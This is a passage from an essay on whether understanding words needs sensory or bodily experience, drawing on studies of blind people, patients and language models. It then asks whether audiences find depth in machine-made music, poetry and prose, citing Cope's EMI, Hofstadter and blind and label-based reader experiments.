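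Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist born without colour vision, gives the most direct testimony. He had studied the physics of light and the physiology of the eye thoroughly, and he wrote that none of it helped him understand "the true nature of colours". Someone who holds that a word's meaning is its use can reply that Nordby used colour words correctly in scientific papers and lacked only the experience of colour. Chalmers takes a middle view and thinks that a being without vision could grasp "red" only partially.

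The two sides agree about most of the facts. People who have never seen colours can refer to them, reason about them and explain them, but don't know what they look like. The two sides still disagree about whether the look of red is part of what "red" means or just something that most people who use the word happen to know.

Blind people are also a poor substitute for a machine with no senses, because they can feel that a peach is round and soft, and smell whether it is ripe. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals*, people had to convey words by silent gestures. Blind people produced relatively fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but not for things they could hold, such as a banana, which people in both groups might mime peeling. The brain also adapts to blindness. *Towards Strong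 Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that the occipital lobe, which handles vision in sighted people, responds to language in blind people, and this may help some of them understand difficult sentences better than sighted people do.

These studies show that people can understand words without one of the senses, at least if they have others, but not that anyone could understand words without any senses at all. They also don't test Thompson's idea that things matter to an organism because it must stay alive, since every participant had a living body.

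### Does the body take part in understanding?

If understanding a word meant reliving the experience, people who can't relive it should have trouble understanding the word. Lawrence Barsalou proposed a theory of this kind in 1999. He argued that when people think of something, their brains partly re-create the states they were in when they perceived or handled it. On this account, thinking of salt partly involves tasting it again, and the brain represents salt through its record of past tastings rather than through the abstract symbols used in other theories.

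Some brain scans fit this well. In 2012 Alfonso Barrós-Loscertales and colleagues reported that reading words such as "salt" activates brain regions that process taste. Earlier, Olaf Hauk and colleagues had found that reading "lick", "pick" and "kick" activates areas of the motor cortex close to those that move the tongue, fingers and foot.

However, this sort of activity could be a by-product of understanding. Someone who hears the word "lemon" may begin to salivate, but she doesn't understand the word by salivating. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* lists three possibilities, taken from Ostarek and Bottini: re-creating an experience might be necessary for understanding a word, might help without being necessary, or might make no difference. Researchers can't tell these apart using scans, so they have looked for effects on behaviour.

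The best-known of these was the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. Participants read sentences and decided whether they made sense. To say yes, some had to move a hand towards their body to reach a button and others had to move it away. Some sentences described a movement towards the reader, such as "Open the drawer", and others a movement away, such as "Close the drawer". People answered faster when the two directions matched. Glenberg and Kaschak found the same effect even for sentences in which nothing moves, such as one about telling somebody a story.

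The calculation has to allow for the possibility that one hand movement, or one type of sentence, is faster anyway. Suppose the average times, in milliseconds, were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Hand moves towards the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement towards the body | 1,500 | 1,560 |
| Sentence describes movement away | 1,540 | 1,520 |

The mismatched cases average 1,550 milliseconds and the matched cases 1,510, so the effect is 40 milliseconds. If pulling the hand back were simply easier, both numbers in the middle column would fall by the same amount and the effect would not change.

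Many researchers cited the finding as evidence that people use their motor systems to understand language. In 2022 Richard Morey and colleagues, including Glenberg and Kaschak, published a replication of one version of the experiment, run in 18 laboratories. They had registered their plan in advance so that nobody could choose the most favorable analysis after seeing the results. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero.

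This result takes away one of the most popular pieces of evidence that the motor system's contribution to understanding makes a difference, and it is a good reason to be careful with similar effects that only one or two small studies support. It doesn't refute Barsalou, because the motor system might contribute to understanding without changing how fast people press buttons, and other versions of the experiment might still show the effect.

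### Patients who cannot move normally

Diseases that affect movement provide a stronger test of whether people need a working motor system to understand words for actions. In 2008 Véronique Boulenger and colleagues tested patients with Parkinson's disease. People usually recognize a word faster if it has just flashed up too briefly for them to notice. Without their medication, the patients showed almost no such benefit for action verbs but still showed it for names of objects. The benefit for verbs returned when they took the medication.

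That is suggestive, but the patients still knew what "kick" meant and were only slower to benefit from a hint. Thomas Bak and colleagues had described more serious problems with verbs in 2001, in patients with motor neurone disease who also had dementia and language loss. The disease had damaged areas at the front of the brain that are important for language, so the patients' trouble with verbs may not have come from their trouble with moving.

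Evidence from other patients points the opposite way. Gilles Vannuscorps and colleagues (2016) followed a patient with a degenerative brain disease whose ability to carry out actions got steadily worse while knowledge of actions stayed intact. A defender of Barsalou could reply that such a patient has decades of movement to remember. A closer parallel to people born blind would be someone who never made the movements. Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza studied people born with no arms or very short ones, and found across eight experiments that they could recognize, predict and remember other people's arm movements as efficiently as anyone else. The experiments mostly used movements that participants watched rather than sentences, but the results count against the idea that people understand an action by rehearsing it.

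The evidence from movement favours the middle possibility on Ostarek and Bottini's list, or perhaps the last. The motor system may help people with action words, but there is little evidence that they need it to understand them.

### What language models know about the senses

Language models make it possible to test how much can be understood from words alone, which studies of blind or paralysed people cannot do. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Qihui Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares several models' ratings of about 4,442 words with two existing sets of ratings by people. One set, from 829 people, includes questions that have little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a thing is. The other, from 3,500 people, covers how much someone experiences a thing through each of six senses, including sensation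 inside the body, and how much they use body parts such as the hand, foot or mouth to interact with it.

The models' answers matched people's most closely on non-sensory questions, less closely on questions about the senses, and least closely on questions about movement. On questions related to vision, models trained on images as well as text matched people more closely than text-only models did.

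This fits the idea that a concept such as "flower" includes things that text doesn't supply. But the low scores for movement may also arise because people rarely write down anything as obvious as using a hand to pick up a cup. A model could do badly for that reason even if words would have been enough had people written them. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The benefit of images isn't certain either. Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's models to judge the similarity of colours, tastes, musical pitches and other stimuli from descriptions. The models' answers correlated with people's in all six areas tested. GPT-4, which the researchers assumed had also learned from images, was not especially better at the visual ones. Models trained with and without images also tend to differ in size and other training, so it is hard to tell what caused any improvement.

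Xu's models are now old. In experiments published in 2026, Xie and Alanwar tested six models that handle both images and text by giving them a picture and a written statement that conflicted with it. An ideal observer would rely less on the picture as it became less reliable. The models adjusted in the right direction but by only 11 to 82 percent of the ideal amount, and many of their answers just repeated the text. So a model trained on thousands of pictures of ripe tomatoes may still answer "red" because of its training on text.

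### GPT-4 and the fairy tales

Hauptman and colleagues also gave their questions about colourful objects to GPT-4, so theirs is one of the few experiments to compare sighted people, blind people and a language model on the same task. Individual sighted people's answers correlated with those of the sighted reference group at 0.72 on average, and blind people's at 0.59. Both groups' answers correlated with GPT-4's at about 0.5. Like the people, GPT-4 gave more colours to objects that would benefit from them, but it made large errors on a few items, such as scrapbooking tape.

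The researchers also calculated how many more colours each group gave to one member of a pair than to the other. On this measure, GPT-4 agreed with blind people (0.60) but not reliably with sighted people (0.23). Blind and sighted people agreed with each other (0.51). Hauptman and colleagues infer that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colour in partly different ways. With only 30 pairs, though, the difference between 0.23 and 0.51 could be due to chance.

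Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Xu's and Marjieh's groups both counted GPT-4 among the models that had learned from images. OpenAI has published very little about how it trained the model. If the training included images, GPT-4's answers are weaker evidence that people could learn all this from language.

When asked about instruction manuals, GPT-4 began its explanation with "Most I've seen". This version couldn't take in pictures, so it hadn't seen any manuals in the ordinary sense. It had learned how people, most of whom can see, justify such answers. The blind participant in the same table of examples said that a manual should have a single colour so that it is easy to find among other booklets, a reason that doesn't depend on having seen one.

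The model also had far more text to learn from. Xie and Alanwar report that a person encounters between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, which is a thousand to a hundred thousand times less than a large language model's training text. Even rare remarks about animals become numerous in that much text. According to Hauptman and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly labels aardvarks as brown and axolotls as pink. Smaller models sometimes label bananas as green, because people mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual. Half of blind people also get the banana's colour wrong, but they don't seem to make that particular mistake.

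### Knowing about an experience and having it

As with the colour ratings, how closely a model agrees with people would not show whether it experiences anything. Someone who has lost her sense of smell could still rate "rose" highly for smell, because she knows what roses are like for others. A three-year-old has vivid experience of mud and custard but would do very badly at rating 4,442 words on a scale.

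The ratings do measure knowledge about experience, which can be part of understanding a word. A speaker who didn't know that roses smell would have missed something about "rose". Xie and Alanwar compare language models with people born blind, because they think both get the relations between words from text and have to infer the rest from those relations instead of perceiving it. The comparison is fair for colour but less so for almost everything else. A blind person who reads that velvet is soft has felt soft things, but a model trained only on text has to infer what it knows about softness from words, just as it does for redness.

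The strongest remaining argument that words need experience is that blind people may understand "red" because their other words connect with things they have touched and heard, much as Floridi and colleagues' reader can learn "uranium" because she has handled metal. This is plausible, but the success of blind people supports it no more than it supports the relational view, because nobody can study a person who has never had any senses.

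### Tests for each side

Experiments on models could help, since engineers can choose what a model learns from. They could train three copies of a model on the same text, then give one extra writing about how people move and use objects, give the second recordings from a robot's joints and touch sensors, and leave the third unchanged. If the extra writing raised the model's agreement with people about movement as much as the recordings did, Xu's result would probably reflect what people leave out of their writing. If only the recordings helped, the case that understanding needs a body would be much stronger, at least for a body that moves and senses.

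The most useful result for Barsalou's theory would be a failure of understanding, such as people mistaking "kick" for "throw" when the part of the motor cortex that controls the leg is temporarily disrupted. His critics would have to concede part of their argument if many laboratories could repeat that result. If people who had been unable to move their limbs since birth understood such verbs in fine detail, the theory's defenders would have to accept that understanding them doesn't require re-creating one's own movements.

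To answer the question about colour, we would need someone like Nordby who later gains colour vision. Ayelet McKyton and colleagues (2023) studied four patients born without colour vision who had received gene therapy in one eye. The patients could detect some colours with the treated eye that they couldn't detect with the other, but they still showed no colour vision on standard tests, so the treatment is not yet good enough to answer the question.

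Suppose a better treatment worked fully. Before anyone told the patient which colour was which, a researcher could show her plain patches and ask her to name them. She would already know that yellow is lighter than blue and that orange lies between yellow and red. If she named most of the patches correctly, the relations she had learned from words would have been enough to identify experiences she had never had before, and this would strongly support the relational view. If she could not begin to match names to patches, she would seem to have understood "red" less well than her fluent use of the word had suggested.

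## Can an audience find depth where no one had an experience?

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, mathematics and music, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether a computer program would ever write beautiful music. He thought that a program able to compose like Chopin or Bach would have to make its own way through the world, struggling and feeling as it went. He called the idea that a cheap desktop machine might soon produce the pieces those composers might have written had they lived longer "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". In 1995 he found a mazurka (a Polish dance) in the style of Chopin in a book about the computer program that had composed it.

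### The program called Emmy

David Cope, a composer who taught at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had been working on the program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI, pronounced "Emmy"), since 1981. Hofstadter's *Sounds Like Bach* reduces its method to two steps, chopping up and reassembling. The program takes several pieces by one composer, looks for recurring patterns, and joins fragments into a new piece under two constraints. Each voice must move from one fragment to the next much as it does in the originals, and each fragment must appear in the same kind of place as it did there, so that a closing phrase, for instance, ends up near a close. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where a piece must fit its neighbours and also make sense in the picture. UC Santa Cruz (1996) described EMI as the only one of about a hundred composing programs that worked by analysing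 and recombining existing music.

Hofstadter says he would have paid little attention to EMI if he had only read about its design, but playing its mazurka changed his mind. He knew Chopin's fifty or sixty mazurkas very well, and in *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer* he recalls that the new one sounded slightly nostalgic and "not emotionally empty". He wasn't sure he would have accepted it as a lost work by Chopin, but he could easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin wrote it.

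The best-known test of EMI took place at the University of Oregon in 1997. The pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces, one by Bach, one by EMI and one by her husband, Steve Larson, who taught music theory at the university. According to *Computer composes music*, a press report from the time, the audience thought EMI's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer, which hurt Larson's feelings. The Computer History Museum names Hofstadter as the organizer and places him at Oregon, but he was a professor at Indiana University.

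This was a very small test. If the audience had collectively assigned one piece to each composer at random, it would have had a one in three chance of getting all three wrong, because two of the six possible assignments give every piece to the wrong composer. A large audience doesn't help much, because everyone in it heard the same three pieces.

Having one pianist play everything was a sensible precaution. Cope complained that the first three reviews of his disc *Bach by Design* were mainly about how stiff the performances sounded. But the pianist also shaped every phrase the audience heard, so some of the expression may have been hers.

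EMI's results at Hofstadter's own lectures were less impressive. He used to play a handful of short two-voice pieces, warning that at least one was by Bach and at least one by the program. Usually about two thirds of the audience identified the real Bach. The program did better at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, where nearly all the composition and theory teachers took its mazurka for Chopin's and Chopin's for the computer's. Cope also used to play a similar guessing game with audiences. Hutson (2016) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Musical Creativity* that no one had formally studied whether listeners could tell the difference. Hutson also describes a conference in Germany where a man pushed Cope and told him that music was dead and that he had killed it.

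### Three gloomy conclusions

Hofstadter took the mazurka almost as hard. In his essay "Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye", and again in *Sounds Like Bach*, he considers three conclusions that he might have to draw if EMI kept producing pieces that moved him:

1. Chopin is much shallower than he had thought.
2. Music is much shallower than he had thought.
3. The human mind is much shallower than he had thought.

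He presents these as worries from his gloomier moods, not as settled beliefs. They trouble him because he had always thought of music as a message from one soul to another. In an abstract held in the ISEA Archives, he states the underlying assumption that a piece's meaning seems to come largely from the feelings of the person who first conceived the notes.

EMI's mazurka may show that listeners can't infer a composer's feelings from the notes, but it doesn't show that Chopin lacked those feelings or didn't use them when composing. Similarly, someone who finds out that a convincing love letter was forged learns that such letters aren't proof of love, but the forgery doesn't show that the people who wrote genuine ones felt nothing.

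The conclusions about music and the mind depend on how much the program did by itself. Hofstadter fears that a few chips could bypass the hundred billion neurons of a human brain. But EMI began with finished mazurkas, which were already the product of such a brain. It reused Chopin's habits of melody and harmony, and if those habits owed anything to nostalgia for Poland, the new piece could sound nostalgic for the same reason. Cope (1999) makes the related argument in *Facing the Music* that EMI's music belongs with the rest of human music because it results from a collaboration between people and the machines they have built.

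The evidence therefore counts against only part of Hofstadter's 1979 prediction. A program that had never lived wrote short pieces that experts took for Chopin. But he also predicted that programs wouldn't find new *kinds* of beauty for a long time, and a program that recombines Chopin doesn't refute that.

Language models also learn from the work of people who had experiences. A test of whether depth can arise without any experience behind it would need a program that had never processed human art. AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, comes close. Chess players have called some of its games beautiful and return to study them, although few would say the games express anything.

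### Poems that people took for Shakespeare's

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh published two experiments on poetry. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare*, they asked ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot now several generations old, for poems in the style of well-known poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot. Then 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one of the poets and five imitations of that poet, and judged which ones a human had written.

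They were right 46.6 percent of the time. With 16,340 judgments, the standard deviation for pure guessing is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 16,340) ≈ 0.0039

or about 0.4 percentage points, so the result is more than eight standard deviations below 50 percent. Judgments by the same reader aren't fully independent, but luck is still a poor explanation. To do reliably worse than chance, readers must have noticed some difference between the two groups of poems and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

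In the second experiment, people rated poems instead of guessing their source. Those who knew nothing about the authors liked ChatGPT's poems better and called them more moving and profound, according to the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?*. Pitt Magazine's *If ChatGPT wrote this poem, would you like it more?* (2025) quotes Machery calling such poems "more human than human". Porter and Machery's explanation for both results, as summarized by Nature Asia, is that people enjoyed the imitations more because they were more direct and easier to understand, and assumed the poems they enjoyed were human because they expected to prefer human poems.

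The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the poems in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He and the participants could both be reporting accurately, because a banal poem can please someone who reads it once. About nine in ten of the participants said they read poetry a few times a year at most. Aesthetic depth includes the power to reward repeated attention, and an Eliot poem that confuses people at first may still occupy them months later. Participants who called a poem "profound" after one reading were at best predicting that it would reward rereading.

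Blind tests in other arts have given similar results. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* reviews research in which people could detect the output of early programs but often did no better than chance with later ones, whether the works were pictures, poems or prose. Some participants felt certain of their answers but scored near chance.

### Imitating fifty authors

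A better test would include expert readers and human writers doing the same task as the AI. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each author, the writers received twenty sample excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed summary of what should happen in the passage. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini received the same instructions.

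The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the work of each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, cut them into short excerpts and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained the author's copy of the model to turn each description back into the original excerpt. They excluded the passages that the human writers had to imitate from the training.

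Readers compared a passage by a human with one by a machine, without knowing which was which. They chose the better written one or, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the 28 writers themselves, who never judged their own work. The other 516 readers had college degrees but no special training in literature.

| How often readers chose the machine's passage | Experts, quality | Experts, style | Others, quality | Others, style |
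|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with instructions only | 27% | 29% | 57% | 51% |
| Model fine-tuned on the author | 58% | 74% | 70% | 80% |

The second row gives the researchers' own estimates. The first row comes from their odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the machine's passage with the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the machine's passage with probability *p*, this ratio is

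*p*/(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*)/*p* = (*p*/(1 − *p*))²

The squaring makes a preference look larger than it is. For style after fine-tuning, the experts' odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to a 74 percent preference, or a little under three to one rather than eight to one.

The experts' change of mind is still remarkable. They rejected the machine's prose almost three times out of four when it came from instructions alone, but after fine-tuning they preferred it by a modest margin on quality and a large one on style. Chakrabarty and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning removed habits that had annoyed the experts, especially clichés. A program for detecting machine-written text flagged 97 percent of the earlier passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones.

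The experts also agreed far more than the other readers did. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, the experts scored 0.67 on the quality of the fine-tuned comparisons and the other readers scored 0.12. The experts were evidently responding to something in the text. This is encouraging for a formalist such as Hanslick, because trained readers found the quality they value in passages whose immediate producer had no feelings to put into them.

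But neither side in the comparison was writing from its own life. Both had to recreate a passage in Han Kang's style, and she had already decided what happened in it. The machine could learn from her complete works, while the human writers had twenty excerpts. The experiment therefore shows which side imitated her better over a page or so. It did not compare the machine's writing with novelists' own best work, or test whole novels, which Chakrabarty and colleagues say the models they used could not write unaided.

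Ordinary readers' preference for machine prose does not depend entirely on this design. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a blind quiz in *The New York Times* in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the machine passages. The margin is small and the quiz-takers were not a random sample, but the result is close to the 57 percent in the table.

### Depth in the work, the making and the response

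People who ask whether a machine's poem is deep may be asking about the poem itself, about how it came to exist, or about what it does for its readers. Hanslick looked for the value of music in the work itself. Danto thought a work's history helps determine what it expresses, and Chiang emphasizes the choices that go into making it. Many readers would say a poem is deep if it stays with them.

Let *R*(*x*, *b*) be a reader's response to a work *x* when the reader believes *b* about its origin. A blind test compares two works while telling readers nothing about either:

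*R*(machine's work, nothing) − *R*(person's work, nothing)

A blind study measures readers' responses directly. It also gives some evidence about the works, as long as the readers have the skill and time to notice what is in them. It gives no evidence about whether it matters how a work was made, because the design hides that from everyone.

A label test keeps the work the same and changes what readers believe:

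*R*(*x*, "a person made it") − *R*(*x*, "a machine made it")

The difference shows how much people's responses depend on their beliefs about how a work was made. How it was actually made doesn't appear in this expression either, and a false label has the same effect as a true one.

Porter and Machery's second experiment also tested the effect of labels. They split 696 people into three groups, telling one that humans wrote the poems, another that AI did, and the third nothing about who wrote them. People who thought the poems came from AI rated them lower on 13 of 14 qualities, regardless of who had actually written them. So ChatGPT's poems benefited from being easy to read but lost much of their appeal when readers thought a machine had written them.

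Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues ran a similar study with pictures in 2023. An image generator made every picture, but the researchers randomly labelled each one as human or AI work. The human label raised ratings for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. Daniel Shank and colleagues called the corresponding effect in music "AI composer bias" in a 2023 paper of that name.

Bellaiche's participants rated pictures as more profound when the label said a person had made them, although no person had. People can therefore respond to a work as deep even if its maker felt nothing, and it helps if they believe that somebody felt something. It remains unclear whether they were wrong to find depth in these pictures, or wrong to find less of it when the label was "AI".

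*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports interviews with writers who learned, after choosing the passages they preferred, that fine-tuned models had generated them. The paper describes profound reactions, and many of the writers decided that the value of writing lay in the process and intention behind it rather than in the finished text. If accused of changing their criteria because they disliked the result, they could answer that they had never needed to separate the process from the text before, because until recently good prose always came from a person.

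### Prejudice or knowledge

Some of the label effect must be prejudice. Readers in Porter and Machery's experiment rated rhythm, among other qualities, and an author's past cannot change the rhythm of a line already on the page. A reader who hears a clumsier rhythm after seeing the word "AI" is mistaken. When a label lowers ratings for nearly every quality, readers are probably letting a general dislike affect all their ratings. Bellaiche and colleagues also found that the label's effect on ratings of profundity and worth depended on people's attitudes to AI, which would be odd if people were only taking account of a fact about the picture.

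Originality is harder to dismiss in this way. Whether a phrase is original depends on what its author had read, so information about the author is relevant. The same goes for sincerity. In 1995 a man living in Switzerland, using the name Binjamin Wilkomirski, published *Fragments* as a memoir of surviving Nazi camps as a small child. It won prizes, but by the end of 1999 investigators had shown that he spent the war in Switzerland, and his publisher had withdrawn it. Readers who no longer found the book moving had good reason to change their minds, although the text had not changed.

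However, instrumental music, unlike a memoir, isn't presented as a true account of its creator's life, so the label has less to correct. A lyric poem about grief falls between the two, since poets often invent their speakers but readers often take the grief to be the poet's own. If the label effect is partly a correct response to a work's origin, it should be larger for confessional poems than for mazurkas, and larger for judgments of sincerity than for judgments of rhythm.

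Walton's tests for the correct category of a work support the view that origin matters, but they don't specify which facts about origin are important. Suppose researchers gave the same poem about exile to three groups, telling the first that the poet had been exiled, the second that a poet who had never left home wrote it to order, and the third that a program wrote it. The gap between the first two groups' ratings would measure how much readers care about lived experience. Any further drop in the third group's ratings would measure how readers feel about machines. If nearly all the loss came from calling the author a program, the objection that a program has never lived would look more like a rationalization than the actual reason for the lower ratings.

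Time matters even more, because every experiment described here measured responses within a few hours at most. Researchers could give people anthologies that mixed human and machine poems of similar initial appeal, then follow up over several years. Ratings would be less informative than behaviour, such as which poems people reread, learned by heart, read at funerals or sent to friends. Some readers would know the sources from the start, and others would learn them after, say, five years.

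A formalist would expect readers to remain attached to the machine's best poems once they learned the source, perhaps after a brief shock. Someone who thinks a poem's depth depends on how it was made would expect attachment to fall and stay low, especially for poems that readers had taken personally. If readers lost interest in machine poems before learning the source, the fault would lie in the poems, and readers in blind tests would have overrated them. If readers valued machine-made art less at first but stopped doing so as it became ordinary, that would suggest their initial reaction was prejudice, though people can also get used to a loss.

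Publishers have a practical interest in the answer. Chakrabarty and colleagues discuss requiring prominent disclosure that a machine wrote a text as one remedy for competition with human authors. They did not test whether disclosure would change their readers' preferences, and they note that people might still buy the machine's book if it were cheap enough. To learn from sales what readers value, researchers would therefore need to price the human and machine books the same.

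Hofstadter knew before he played the mazurka that a program had composed it, so a false belief about its origin can't explain why it seemed expressive to him. If he still wanted to play it ten years later, that would be better evidence of its depth than his shock in 1995.
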